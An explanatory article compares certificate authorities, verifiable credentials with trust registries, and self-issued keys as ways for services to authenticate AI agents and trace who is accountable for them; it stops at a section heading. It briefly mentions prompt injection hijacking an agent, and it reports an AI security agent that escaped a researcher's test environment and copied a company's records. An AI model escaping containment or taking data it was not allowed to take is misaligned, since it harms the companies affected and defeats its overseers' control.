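# Registry-issued credentials and self-issued identity for authenticating accountable AI agents

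## What a service needs to know about an AI agent

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that plans and carries out actions for someone, such as searching websites, sending messages or buying goods. To do this, it often calls online services run by other organisations. Each organisation has to decide whose agent it is, who is accountable for it, and whether its credential is still valid. Standards bodies have worked on the same problems for human users and websites for decades. In 2025 and 2026, they and several academic groups began examining how much of that work applies to agents.

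A service could use three kinds of credential to authenticate an AI agent. Certificate authorities, the audited organisations that already vouch for websites, could issue certificates to agents or to the firms that run them. Other issuers could sign more detailed statements, known as verifiable credentials, while a governed list (a trust registry) records which issuers to believe. Or whoever runs the agent could generate a key and use it without any outsider vouching for it.

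### The booking agent

A small travel company runs a booking agent. Alice, a customer, wants a return flight to Lisbon for under €400, and the agent calls an airline's booking service to buy the ticket. The airline's system is the *service*, the third party that must check the agent's credential. The technical literature calls it the "relying party". The travel company is the *operator*, the person or organisation that runs the agent and can be held accountable for it. Alice is the *principal*, the one the agent acts for, although identity specialists also use that word for any entity a credential names.

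The airline hardly needs to know any of this if the booking goes through as Alice wished. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) gives liability as perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent. If the agent overspends, buys something its user had ruled out, or leaks confidential information, somebody has to work out who bears the loss.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025) also use a holiday booking as an example in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. A user could paste a credit card number into the agent's instructions and ask it to keep to a budget, but the budget would hold only if the model followed the instruction and nobody tricked it. The researchers would rather have the booking service store the card and enforce the spending limit. To do this, the service must be able to verify that the caller is an AI agent,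 that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has permission for the action. Their scheme centres on the user, but in Alice's booking a company stands between her and the airline, and the airline may care more about that company than about her.

### Keys, signatures and credentials

Nearly every proposal starts from a *key pair*. The agent's software generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may see. No one can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. The holder uses the private key to compute a *signature* on a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. The check fails if even one character of the message changes.

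An old signature is weak evidence, because an eavesdropper may have copied it. The airline therefore sends a fresh random number, the challenge, and the agent signs it. A correct answer is *proof of possession*: it shows that the caller can use the private key now, and the key never crosses the network. Some newer designs include this proof in each request. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes one in which the agent signs the request's method and address together with a timestamp and a single-use number. A password, by contrast, is a *bearer* credential, which works for anyone who presents it.

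So far the airline knows only that the caller holds some key. A *certificate* is a statement, signed by a *certificate authority* (CA), that binds a public key to a name, usually a domain name such as the travel company's web address. To check the signature, the airline needs the CA's public key, which may arrive in a certificate from another CA. This chain must end at a *trust anchor*, a public key or list that the verifier accepts without further proof and uses as the basis for trusting other keys. Web browsers, for example, come with a list of CA keys that they accept in this way.

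A *decentralised identifier* (DID) follows a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) format and resolves to a document listing its controller's public keys. Depending on the type of DID, that document may be stored on a website or a shared ledger, or software may derive it from the key itself. If the document can change, the controller can replace a key and keep the same identity, which is called *key rotation*. A DID alone is not evidence of who controls it. An identity is *self-issued* when the only proof behind it is control of a key that its holder generated.

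A *verifiable credential* (VC), also a W3C format, is a signed set of claims about a subject that the holder can show to any verifier. A trade body might sign one stating that the travel company holds a licence. South and colleagues think the main advantage of VCs is privacy, since the holder can disclose only the claims that a transaction requires and need not route every check through one central login provider. VCs take more engineering than established login systems, which already have well-tested ways to handle renewal and revocation. Anyone can sign a VC, so the airline also needs to know which signers to believe. A *trust registry* is a governed list of which *issuers* (parties that sign statements about others, CAs included) may make which kinds of claim. An airline that relies on such a registry has made it a trust anchor.

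Any of these credentials can become unsafe to trust before it expires, for instance when a thief copies the private key. *Revocation* means declaring a credential invalid early. The *exposure window* is the time between when a key is compromised and when the service stops accepting it.

### Which key, whose key, what it may do, who answers

When a travel company's AI agent books a flight for Alice, the airline can use a signed challenge to verify which key the agent holds. To learn whose key it is, the airline needs a further statement, such as a certificate containing the travel company's domain name. That certificate doesn't show whether the agent has permission to spend €400 of Alice's money. Who pays for a wrong booking is a legal question, for which a credential can at most provide evidence.

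Engineers have long separated authentication, which confirms an identity, from authorisation, which settles what that identity may do. Flanagan stresses that knowing which software sent a request reveals very little about whether the service should allow it, and that a service can often check an agent's authority without learning who granted it. The airline could accept a token good for one purchase of up to €400 and learn a name only when it has to issue the ticket. Limiting what services learn protects privacy, because if many services can link an agent's requests to one another and to a person, they could work out that the person wanted a flight compatible with a medical condition, in time for a job interview, and wanted to keep the trip from their current employer.

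AI agents are not legal entities, so a person or a corporation has to answer for them, as Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They use the term *identity binding* for authenticating that party's legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions, much as a licence plate and a registry link a car to a driver. The link need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when someone has a legal claim, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The link can also point to several parties, since the employee who used the agent, the manager who reviewed its work and the corporation that employs them may each carry some of the responsibility.

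### What a credential may name

The phrase "the agent" is ambiguous. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four things that a machine credential can name, and argue that people who confuse them choose the wrong tool. The table applies these distinctions to the travel company.

| What the credential names | Typical form | How long it lasts | In the booking example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model: trained weights and their origin | Model card, hash of the weights | Until retraining | The language model that the travel company rents from an AI developer |
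| The configured agent: instructions, persona, tools | Agent card, hash of the instructions | A session or a task | The company's booking assistant, with its instructions and its access to the airline |
| The running process | Short-lived certificate or token | Briefly, often no longer than the process | The one process that is handling Alice's request |
| The delegated authority | Access token that records on whose behalf the agent acts | As long as the grant | Permission to buy one return ticket for under €400 |

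The airline learns something different from identifying the model, the configured agent or the running process. Thousands of companies may rent the same model, so a hash of its weights does not identify the travel company. The configured agent is closer to what most people mean by "the agent", but its instructions and tools can change at any time. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related weaknesses at this level. An attacker can plant new instructions in text that the agent reads (*prompt injection*) or steal its credentials without changing the underlying model. A credential for the running process identifies which execution the airline is dealing with, but does not guarantee what that process will do next.

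Delegated authority differs from the other three because any of them can carry it. It passes along a *delegation chain*, the sequence of grants from a person or organisation to an agent and on to its sub-agents. In the booking example, Alice authorises the travel company, the company authorises its agent, and the agent may hand the payment step to a sub-agent. Permissions should only shrink at each step, so that the sub-agent cannot buy a €900 ticket. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that would let the airline check the chain back to Alice across several steps.

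The engineers who write the relevant standards are still arguing over the same distinctions. Flanagan reports that at the 127th meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet protocols, a joint session of two working groups discussed how loosely existing standards separate a piece of software from a particular running instance of it. Flanagan also raises the case of an agent that creates a sub-agent, and asks what the service at the other end needs to know about it. The airline has a more basic problem, because the model hash, the agent's configuration and the process certificate can all be in order without any of them naming a party that it could sue.

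### Four conditions for trusting an agent's ID

The idea of giving each running AI system an ID of its own goes back to Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*. Their unit is the *instance*, roughly one user's chat session with a system. An ID consists of a unique identifier and a set of attributes, which might include the deployer's name, safety documentation or a record of earlier incidents. Before a service can rely on what an ID contains, they argue, four conditions have to hold:

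1. The ID that the service received is the one its author created.
2. The claimed author is the real author.
3. The ID belongs to the instance that is calling.
4. The service trusts the author.

Each of the first three conditions has a corresponding attack. Someone may alter the ID on its way to the service, forge an ID in another party's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Chan and colleagues point to existing defenses: encrypted connections against alteration, digital signatures against forgery, and methods already used to bind records of origin to images and other content against misuse of a genuine ID. They leave the fourth condition aside because of the social questions it involves. Meeting all four conditions does not guarantee that the attributes are accurate, since an honest author can make mistakes or let documents go out of date. Chan and colleagues note that, as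 of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it.

Suppose the travel company signs an ID for its booking agent, and the airline accepts a certain CA as a trust anchor. The CA's certificate ties the signing key to the company's domain name. The airline can use that key to verify that the ID is unaltered and comes from the domain's holder. The trust anchor therefore satisfies the first two conditions, as long as the CA is honest and has kept its own key safe.

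The anchor can do little to establish the third condition. A certificate covers a key, but the airline wants to know about the program using it. Proof of possession helps by showing that the caller at least has access to the private key. However, a copy of the agent that includes the key will also pass the test, as will the original agent after an attacker has hijacked it.

An anchor only partly establishes whether the airline can trust the author. By accepting the CA, the airline agrees to believe only that a given key belongs to a given domain, and a dishonest travel company can own a domain too. Issuers in a trust registry could also attest that the company holds a licence or carries insurance, but the airline would then depend on those issuers and on whoever decides which issuers the registry lists. With a self-issued key, the airline has no outside party to rely on. It can verify that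 today's caller holds the same key as last month's, and has to judge the caller on that record, knowing that anyone can generate a thousand keys and pose as a thousand customers (a *Sybil attack*).

### How agents identify themselves today

Most agents in use fall far short of this. *Back to the Future*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in August 2026, describes current practice based on public comments and NIST's industry contacts. According to the paper, people commonly hand their own passwords to agents, and developers give them fixed API keys (secret strings that open a service's programming interface) or long-lived access tokens. These are all bearer credentials that are quick to set up.

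If Alice gives the booking agent her airline password, the airline's log shows that Alice signed in and bought a ticket. If she later complains that she never wanted the flight, the airline can't tell from the log whether she or the agent ordered it. The airline has lost *non-repudiation*, the ability to show that a party did what it now denies. NIST says non-repudiation matters most for financial transactions and the sharing of health information. A similar problem arises when someone runs an agent on their own computer under their own user account, because the agent's commands then look like the user's.

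A shared API key also obscures who is calling. If the travel company uses one key for all its agents and customers, the airline can see which account a request falls under but can't tell which agent sent it or for whom. It also can't distinguish the company from a thief who has the key. NIST notes that such keys often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that they tend to give access to the whole interface, with no finer control over what an agent may do there. Access tokens can carry limits on their use, but a long-lived token can remain valid long after the short-lived agent that received it is gone, and anyone who finds it during that time can use it. In each case, the credential determines whether the caller gets in but doesn't identify the caller or who is accountable for it.

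Shared keys and borrowed passwords also apply to only one service. If the booking agent malfunctions and the airline cancels its key, the agent can continue at another airline, where nothing connects it to the trouble at the first. Chan and colleagues described this weakness in 2024.

It is hard to know how common these habits are. Otsuka and colleagues cite second-hand figures that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right and 45.6% run them on shared API keys. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but they are broadly consistent with other accounts. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, told NIST in March that current practice in AI frequently violates basic security principles.

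NIST warns against relying on a human to approve each step. Users who face a stream of requests learn to click "allow" without reading, so their approval is weak evidence of what they wanted. NIST recommends giving every agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it, with short lifetimes, narrow permissions and proof of possession instead of bearer secrets. Standards already exist for much of this, and NIST (2026) followed up in September with final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

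That advice is practical inside a single company, where one department can issue all the credentials and watch all the systems. NIST concedes that consumer-facing services have a harder time, because they have little or no control over the identity of the agents that reach them and sometimes can't tell an agent from a human. The concept paper that set out NIST's work, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), limited the initial effort to agents within enterprises. It left external agents from untrusted sources, which for the airline include the travel company's booking agent, for a possible later round. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and NIST is planning a demonstration project based on them.

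## The case for certificate authorities

Supporters of certificate authorities (CAs) point first to the web's record. When Alice opens the airline's website, her browser checks a certificate without asking her anything. A few dozen audited CAs issue certificates for nearly all encrypted websites, and browser and operating system makers decide which CAs to accept. A company that runs an AI agent usually owns a domain name already, so it could join this system cheaply.

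The summary line of *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* (Sine, 2026) is "The internet already has the blueprint." Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and would profit if every agent needed one. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, also proposes extending the web's existing infrastructure to agents. There is some evidence that this saves money. GoDaddy estimates that building its agent registry on existing certificate services saved about three months of engineering.

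### How a browser checks a certificate

A CA keeps its most valuable private key offline and rarely uses it. The matching public key is in a *root certificate*, one of the trust anchors on the browser's list. The CA uses the root key to sign *intermediate certificates*, whose keys stay online and sign the *end certificates* that websites use. If a thief steals an intermediate key, the CA can revoke that intermediate and create another without replacing the root.

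When Alice's browser connects to the airline, the airline's server sends its end certificate and usually the intermediate as well. The browser then does the following:

1. It reads the issuer's name in the end certificate, finds that issuer's certificate, and repeats this until it reaches a root on its list.
2. It verifies the signature on each certificate with the public key in the certificate above.
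3. It confirms that no certificate in the chain has expired, and may also check for revocation.
4. It confirms that every certificate above the last one has a flag allowing its holder to issue others. Otherwise anyone with an ordinary website certificate could act as a CA.
5. It confirms that the end certificate is meant for identifying a server and contains the domain name Alice asked for.

The server also signs part of the opening exchange to prove that it holds the private key. This design is weak because nearly every CA on the list can issue a certificate for any domain. Even if the airline chose its own CA carefully, another CA on the list can still mistakenly certify an impostor.

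### What domain validation proves

Before issuing a certificate, a CA checks that the applicant controls the domain. Most CAs automate this check with a protocol called ACME. The travel company's software requests a certificate, and the CA replies with a random token. The software places the token on the company's website or in its entry in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. If the CA finds the token there, it signs the certificate. The same software handles renewals. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA, issues certificates this way for free to hundreds of millions of websites. An attacker who diverts internet traffic could intercept the CA's check, so Let's Encrypt repeats it from several places on the network.

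This process, *domain validation*, shows that the applicant controlled the domain at the time of the check, but not who the applicant is. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company's payment agent that has to wire $50,000 to a supplier. An attacker registers a domain that resembles the supplier's and gets a valid certificate for it. The payment agent can't tell the difference, because the attacker does control that domain. CAs also sell certificates that require a check of the organisation's legal identity, but Courtney and colleagues note that operators rarely use them for the addresses where agents connect.

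### Who polices the CAs

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each run a *root program*, which decides which root certificates their software accepts. To get in, a CA has to publish its procedures and pass an outside audit, which it must repeat every year. It also has to follow the Baseline Requirements, which CAs and browser makers negotiate in the CA/Browser Forum. When a CA breaks the rules, the companies expect it to publish a report explaining what went wrong.

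A root program can expel a CA by removing its root, or it can reject only certificates issued after a given date, which gives existing customers time to move. Google did the latter in 2024, when it announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established CA, after years of compliance failures. Either penalty can end a CA's business in website certificates, since few sites will pay for one that Chrome rejects. Supporters can fairly point out that few other identity systems have an enforcer with this much power over issuers.

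### Certificate Transparency

Root programs can punish a CA only for mistakes that someone notices. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and issued themselves false certificates that went unnoticed for weeks. Google engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, which makes CAs publish the certificates they issue.

The certificates go into *logs*, public lists that an operator can add entries to but can't secretly remove them from. Logs rely on *hashes*, short fingerprints of data. Changing the data changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same one. The log's software builds a *Merkle tree* by hashing each certificate, then hashing the results in pairs until one top hash remains. The operator signs the top hash together with the number of entries.

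Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends the logs a *precertificate*, which has the same contents but won't work in browsers. Each log returns a *signed certificate timestamp*, which is the log operator's promise to add the entry within a set period, typically 24 hours. The CA puts the timestamps into the final certificate. Chrome and Safari reject certificates without enough timestamps from recognised logs.

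Anyone can check that the log's operator added a certificate as promised by requesting an *inclusion proof*. Suppose a log has eight certificates and the airline wants to confirm that it includes number 3. The log supplies three hashes: one for certificate 4, one covering certificates 1 and 2, and one covering certificates 5 to 8. The airline hashes certificate 3, combines the result with each of these in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the signed top hash. An inclusion proof for a log with *n* entries needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ hashes, so 30 are enough for a billion certificates. A *consistency proof* uses the same method to show that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. A dishonest operator could still show different logs to different people, but anyone who compared the signed top hashes would have evidence of the fraud.

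None of this stops a CA from issuing a false certificate. Log operators don't check whether the domain's owner requested it, so a false certificate for the airline's website still gets valid timestamps. Browsers will accept it until someone notices and the CA or the browser makers act. The airline therefore has to watch the logs or pay a monitoring service to watch them. In September 2015, Google was monitoring the logs and found that Symantec, then one of the largest CAs, had issued a precertificate for google.com without permission. More failures came to light, and by the end of 2018 Chrome had stopped accepting certificates from Symantec's old roots. Logs are less helpful against the fake supplier in the $50,000 example, because the CA that certified the look-alike domain followed the rules.

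### The booking agent logs in

On most websites only the server presents a certificate. In *mutual TLS*, a variant of the web's standard encryption, the caller presents one too. The booking agent could use it to log in to the airline as follows:

1. The agent opens a connection. The airline's server sends its certificate and a signature, and asks for a *client certificate* in return.
2. The agent's software checks the airline's chain, as Alice's browser would.
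3. The agent sends its own certificate and proves possession of its key by signing a hash of the messages exchanged so far, which include fresh random values from both sides.
4. The server checks the signature, and checks the agent's chain up to a CA that the airline accepts for client logins.
5. The server looks up the name in the certificate, finds the travel company's account, and decides what the caller may do there.
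6. The agent sends the booking. Under the scheme that Courtney and colleagues describe, Alice's permission to spend €400 travels separately, in a token.

The airline's records now link the booking to a key that a certificate authority has tied to the travel company's domain. A shared API key would give the airline much weaker evidence.

However, public CAs are withdrawing from step 4. Ristić's *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication* explains that Google changed Chrome's rules in 2025 so that a root on Chrome's list may be used only to identify web servers. According to Encryption Consulting, a security firm, the ban on client login has applied to new intermediates since June 2026 and will apply to new end certificates from 15 March 2027. Google Trust Services' *Client Authentication Certificates (clientAuth) Deprecation* (2025) set an earlier cutoff of April 2026 for Google's own CA.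 Let's Encrypt planned to end its last client certificates in July 2026, and its *Ending TLS Client Authentication* (2025) recommends private CAs for many of these uses. According to DigiCert (2025), a large commercial CA, Google's reasoning is that single-purpose chains are simpler and harder to attack.

The airline therefore can't use Chrome's list to admit agents and has to choose client CAs itself, as Salesforce is doing for the business software that connects to its platform. This weakens the supporters' argument considerably, because the certificate the travel company's agent shows at login will come from a CA that the browser makers don't oversee. The company can still prove cheaply that it controls its domain.

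### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS), which GoDaddy helped develop, tries to fill this gap. It gives each version of an agent a name such as ans://v1.4.2.travel.example.com, based on a domain that the operator controls. A *registration authority* checks control of the domain through ACME and obtains two certificates. A public CA issues the first, which identifies the domain, and a private CA issues the second, which contains the agent's full name. Public CAs can't issue the second because the Baseline Requirements forbid that kind of name.

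The registration authority then records the agent in a transparency log, which works like the logs for website certificates. When the booking agent logs in, the airline checks the second certificate against the private CA's root, which it needs to have installed beforehand. The airline can also check the log to see whether the registration is still valid.

Courtney and colleagues want operators to register a new version whenever an agent's code or configuration changes. The log then records which version the travel company declared and when, but not which version is running. A company that swaps its model without registering the change therefore keeps a valid certificate. Courtney and colleagues leave technical proof of the running code to future work. They also make the Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for companies, optional, so an attacker with a look-alike domain could register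 an agent without one.

A single organisation may run both the registration authority and the log, and could then forge entries. The main proposed remedy is to publish the log's top hash on an independent ledger. That would make it hard to rewrite old entries or backdate new ones, but a false registration made today would still look genuine.

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is in early use, although its specifications are unfinished. It became a Linux Foundation project in November 2026 with the support of eleven organisations. *ANS Developer Documentation* describes a live registration service run by GoDaddy. *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* (Rudra, 2026) reports that AGNTCY, another of the foundation's projects, can check ANS identities in its directory of agents. GoDaddy employees hold three of the five seats on the steering committee, but after the first election,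 due within a year, no company may hold half or more. The project's website, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, calls the specifications drafts under active development, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has not endorsed them. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* reports that a security review in June found placeholder cryptography in the project's sample code.

The same article describes the kind of incident that ANS is meant to address. On October 30, 2026, an AI security agent escaped from a researcher's test environment and copied records from WorkOS, a company that sells login software. WorkOS learned whose agent it was only because the researcher came forward. An ANS certificate would have identified the owner, but an escaped agent has no reason to present one. The certificate would have helped WorkOS only if its system had rejected callers without one.

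### Certificates with fields for agents

Other proposals put more information into the certificate itself. *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) adds a block of agent data to X.509, the format web certificates already use. The proposal is an individual's Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit to the IETF, and it expires in January 2027. The table shows some of what the booking agent's certificate might contain.

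| Field | Value for the booking agent | What the CA must check |
|---|---|---|
| Name | An address under the travel company's domain | That the company controls the domain |
| Owner organisation | The travel company | That the request comes from a platform acting for the company |
| Capabilities | Search, purchase | Only that the words follow the required format |
| Trust level, 0 to 4 | 3, the minimum for purchases | No specific check |
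| Maximum delegation depth | 1, so a payment sub-agent can't create others | No specific check |
| Kill switch | A web address for stopping the agent | No specific check |

The airline is supposed to confirm that the capabilities and the trust level both cover the requested action. The CA's signature shows that nobody has altered those fields since it issued the certificate, but the CA may never have checked that they are right. The draft's sample certificate, for example, wrongly lists purchasing and order approval as capabilities of an agent at trust level 2. Both require level 3, so a service that followed the draft would refuse them.

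In Sharif's earlier *Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)* (2026), an offline root signs an intermediate certificate for each organisation, and the organisation issues its agents certificates that last an hour by default. Five added fields cover a trust score from 0 to 100, permitted tools and spending limits, the delegation chain, the underlying model, and evidence for the agent's declared abilities. The trust score falls over time unless the agent keeps behaving well. But the travel company's own CA would sign the booking agent's score, so the airline would need another reason to believe it. The draft expired in October 2026. Sharif cites a March survey by HID, a company that sells identity products, in which 16% of enterprises said they already issued certificates to AI agents.

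### Certificates inside one organisation

Many companies already issue certificates to their own software through SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs. SPIRE, the most widely used software for it, runs a central CA and a small helper program on each machine. When a program starts, it requests a certificate from the helper. The helper gets the program's details, such as its user account or container, from the operating system and compares them with a list that administrators maintain. If they match, the program gets a short-lived certificate with a name such as spiffe://travel.example/agent/booking, so nobody has to store a password in the program's files.

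SPIFFE is mature, and companies such as Uber run it at large scale. It suits the travel company's internal systems well, because the company controls both the machines and the list. The airline can check these certificates only if the two companies exchange their CAs' public keys, and the airline then depends on the travel company's own records. DigiCert sells a product meant to make such identities useful to outsiders. Its *AI Agent Trust Overview* describes an "AI Agent Passport" that links an agent's SPIFFE identity to its permissions, the organisation that owns it and a named person accountable for it.

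### "Ten Risks of PKI"

The best-known critique of CAs, "Ten Risks of PKI" by the security researchers Carl Ellison and Bruce Schneier, was published in 2000, long before AI agents. (PKI, or public key infrastructure, is the system of keys, certificates and CAs.) They questioned what made a CA an authority on the facts in its certificates, since it didn't assign domain names or register companies. They also pointed out that many people share a name, so someone reading a certificate for "John Robinson" may not know which one it identifies.

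Domain validation answers much of this because domain names are unique and the CA checks who controls the domain without claiming to know who owns it. This works for agents as long as the certificate contains only a domain name. Once CAs start signing trust levels and capability lists, Ellison and Schneier's question applies again.

They also asked who had decided that CAs deserved trust, and how anyone could judge a CA's security practices. Root programs, yearly audits and Certificate Transparency have since addressed both questions reasonably well for website certificates. The private CAs that will issue client certificates to agents have no equivalent so far. Courtney and colleagues hope that a body like the CA/Browser Forum will one day govern registration authorities, but list this as future work.

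Ellison and Schneier also doubted that users would ever look closely at a certificate. This is less of a problem with agents, because the airline's software compares the whole name every time. Their objection about the computer doing the checking still applies, because an attacker who can add a root to its list can make a false certificate pass. Browser makers now maintain and distribute their lists centrally, but an airline that keeps its own list of client CAs has to protect it.

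Later practice has done least to answer the objection that a signature shows which key someone used but not who used it. In 2000 the worry was a virus on the owner's computer. Companies can now keep private keys in hardware that won't release them, which makes theft much harder. But the booking agent needs its key to do its job, so the hardware will also sign for an attacker who has hijacked the agent through prompt injection.

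## The case for verifiable credentials backed by a trust registry

A certificate authority can confirm that the travel company controls its domain, but it has no special knowledge of whether the company holds a travel licence, carries insurance or is accountable for the calling agent. Supporters of verifiable credentials (VCs) want the airline to get each of these facts from an issuer qualified to confirm it. The licensing authority would sign a statement about the licence, the insurer would sign one about the policy, and an auditor would sign its own test results. The agent would carry these statements, and the airline could check them without contacting the issuers.

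This answers Ellison and Schneier's question about what makes a CA an authority on the facts in its certificates, provided that the airline can use the trust registry to check which issuer is competent to make which claim.

The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* gives an example of agents handling an injury insurance claim. The medical providers' agents disclose only the treatment and billing details relevant to the claim. Before accepting liability, a reinsurer's agent checks that the insurer's agent is acting within its delegated authority. Knowing each agent's domain name would not establish whether the insurer's agent had that authority.

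### Issuing a credential

The operator first creates a decentralised identifier (DID) for the agent. In *AgentDID*, a research prototype (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the operator generates two key pairs. The administrative key can change the DID's document, and the operational key signs the agent's everyday messages. The running agent needs only the operational key, so anyone who steals that key can impersonate the agent but can't take over the DID.

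The agent then sends an issuer a signed request listing the claims it wants certified. In AgentDID, the issuer investigates them as follows:

1. It confirms who created the agent, using a trusted registry or a DID published on the creator's own website, and obtains a signed statement from the creator.
2. It sends the agent a fresh prompt and looks in the reply for a hidden statistical watermark that identifies the underlying language model.
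3. It makes test calls to each tool that the agent says it can use.
4. It runs standard benchmarks and records the scores in the credential.
5. If it has the right qualifications, it checks compliance with rules such as data protection law.

This goes much further than a CA's check of a domain name, but the operator could still swap the model after receiving the credential and keep the credential, as with the Agent Name Service. The watermark test also requires the model's output to contain a suitable watermark.

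If the issuer verifies the claims, it signs a credential containing its own DID, the subject's DID, the claims and an expiry date. Credentials in AgentDID averaged 1.23 kilobytes, so an agent can carry several using almost no storage.

### Looking up a DID

To check any of these signatures, the airline needs the signer's public key, which it gets by *resolving* the signer's DID. In did:web:travel.example, "web" names the *method*, the set of rules for finding the DID's document, and "travel.example" identifies the holder. With the web method, the airline's software downloads the document from the travel company's website. With a ledger method, it reads the latest entry on a shared ledger, an entry that only someone with the right private key can change.

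The document need not identify who holds the keys. Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, count this as an advantage, because agents can publish their documents on a publicly readable ledger without revealing who they are. The airline has to get the key holder's identity from the credentials.

### The booking agent presents two credentials

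Suppose the airline sells tickets only to agents of licensed travel companies. The booking agent needs two credentials, and neither is enough alone.

| | Licence credential | Mandate credential |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The national travel regulator | The travel company |
| Subject | The travel company | The booking agent |
| Claim | The company may sell flights | The agent may buy one return ticket to Lisbon for under €400 |
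| Why the airline believes it | The trust registry lists the regulator as an issuer of travel licences | The company can bind itself, and the first credential shows that it has a licence |

The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The airline sends the agent a random number and asks for both credentials.
2. The agent's software puts the credentials and the number into a *verifiable presentation* and signs it with the operational key.
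3. The airline resolves the agent's DID and checks the signature and the number, which together give proof of possession.
4. It resolves the DIDs of the regulator and the travel company, and checks their signatures on the two credentials.
5. It checks the expiry dates and looks for each credential on its issuer's status list, a published record of revocations.
6. It confirms that the mandate names the calling agent, and that the company that signed the mandate is the one named in the licence.
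7. It asks the trust registry whether the regulator may issue travel licences.
8. It compares the booking with the mandate's limits.

A credential isn't secret, because every service that receives one could copy it. Without step 6, which links the mandate to the licence, an unlicensed company could sign its own agent's mandate and attach a copy of a competitor's licence. AgentDID's verifier prevents misuse of copied credentials by requiring each credential's subject to be the agent presenting it. That rule is safe, but taken literally it would also reject the travel company's genuine licence, because the licence's subject is the company rather than the agent.

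In step 7, the airline's query must name both the issuer and the kind of claim. AgentDID's verifier checks only that the issuer is on its list of trusted issuers. A firm listed for running benchmarks could therefore sign travel licences, much as nearly any CA can issue a certificate for any domain. A registry that records which claims each issuer may make limits the damage a careless or dishonest issuer can do.

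The airline can keep copies of the registry's entries and the issuers' keys, so it does not need to contact anyone except the agent for each booking. However, these copies may be out of date.

### Who decides which issuers count

The European Union already runs a registry of this type for electronic signatures and related services. Under its eIDAS regulation, each member state publishes a signed, machine-readable list of approved providers and the services that each may offer. A national supervisory body grants and withdraws approval, and providers must pass an independent audit at least every two years. The European Commission publishes a list of the national lists, so a verifier can find them all from one file. These rules concern people and legal entities, but Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues think the EU could adapt them to AI agents that act for those people and entities.

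The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) manages a different system, which covers organisations worldwide. It oversees the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), the company code that the Agent Name Service makes optional. Regulators in more than 100 jurisdictions use LEIs in their reporting rules. A committee of public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions supervises the foundation. GLEIF also offers a signed version, the verifiable LEI (vLEI), which uses its own chain of credentials:

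- GLEIF approves a group of issuers.
- One of these issuers gives the travel company a credential containing its LEI.
- The company's credential supports further credentials for its officers, such as the chief financial officer.

GLEIF's working paper *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes adding an Agent Mandate Credential at the end of this chain. In its main example, a chief financial officer authorises a treasury agent to exchange currencies up to a set limit for a set period. The agent sends the whole chain to a payment provider with each payment instruction. The provider verifies the chain, confirms that nobody has revoked the mandate, and checks that the payment falls within it. The agent never handles the company's bank login. The officer's signed record of keys would also contain the entry that creates the agent's identifier, tying the agent to that officer from the start.

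This is structured like a CA hierarchy, since every chain leads back to GLEIF, but the issuers check different things and have different supervisors. A vLEI identifies a registered organisation, whereas domain validation only shows control of a web address. The look-alike supplier in the $50,000 example could get a website certificate in minutes, but it would have trouble getting a credential with the real supplier's LEI.

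GLEIF would let companies issue mandates to their own agents. Agents may be numerous and short-lived, with permissions that may change from task to task, so waiting for an outside issuer each time would be impractical. The airline would then have only the travel company's word for what the agent may do. That word is good evidence when the company is accepting an obligation, because its signature makes the mandate hard to disown. Supporters also want credentials from auditors, because a company's word would be poor evidence that its agent is safe or competent.

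Another limit of a mandate is that its text does not show its current state, a distinction that GLEIF draws. The text, such as "one ticket for under €400", stays the same, and a service can store a copy. The state, such as whether the agent has already bought the ticket, can change at any moment. A card network tracks how much credit a customer has left, but with agents there may be no single intermediary that tracks a mandate. The booking agent could show the same valid credential to two airlines and buy two tickets, unless both airlines consulted a shared record.

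*When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?* (Kech, 2026) argues that the law already assigns responsibility adequately, but that businesses lack a fast way to prove which organisation stands behind an agent. Kech, as GLEIF's chief executive, has an interest in the vLEI being the solution. The evidence so far is thin. The main example in *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* (Kech, 2026) is Agent-Anchor, a prototype that came second in one category of a GLEIF hackathon. It lets a customer verify during a call or chat which company an agent belongs to. The Agent Mandate Credential is less advanced. GLEIF has yet to define its fields or a standard way for payment providers to check it, and hasn't decided whether an agent may pass a mandate on to a sub-agent.

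### The TU Berlin prototype

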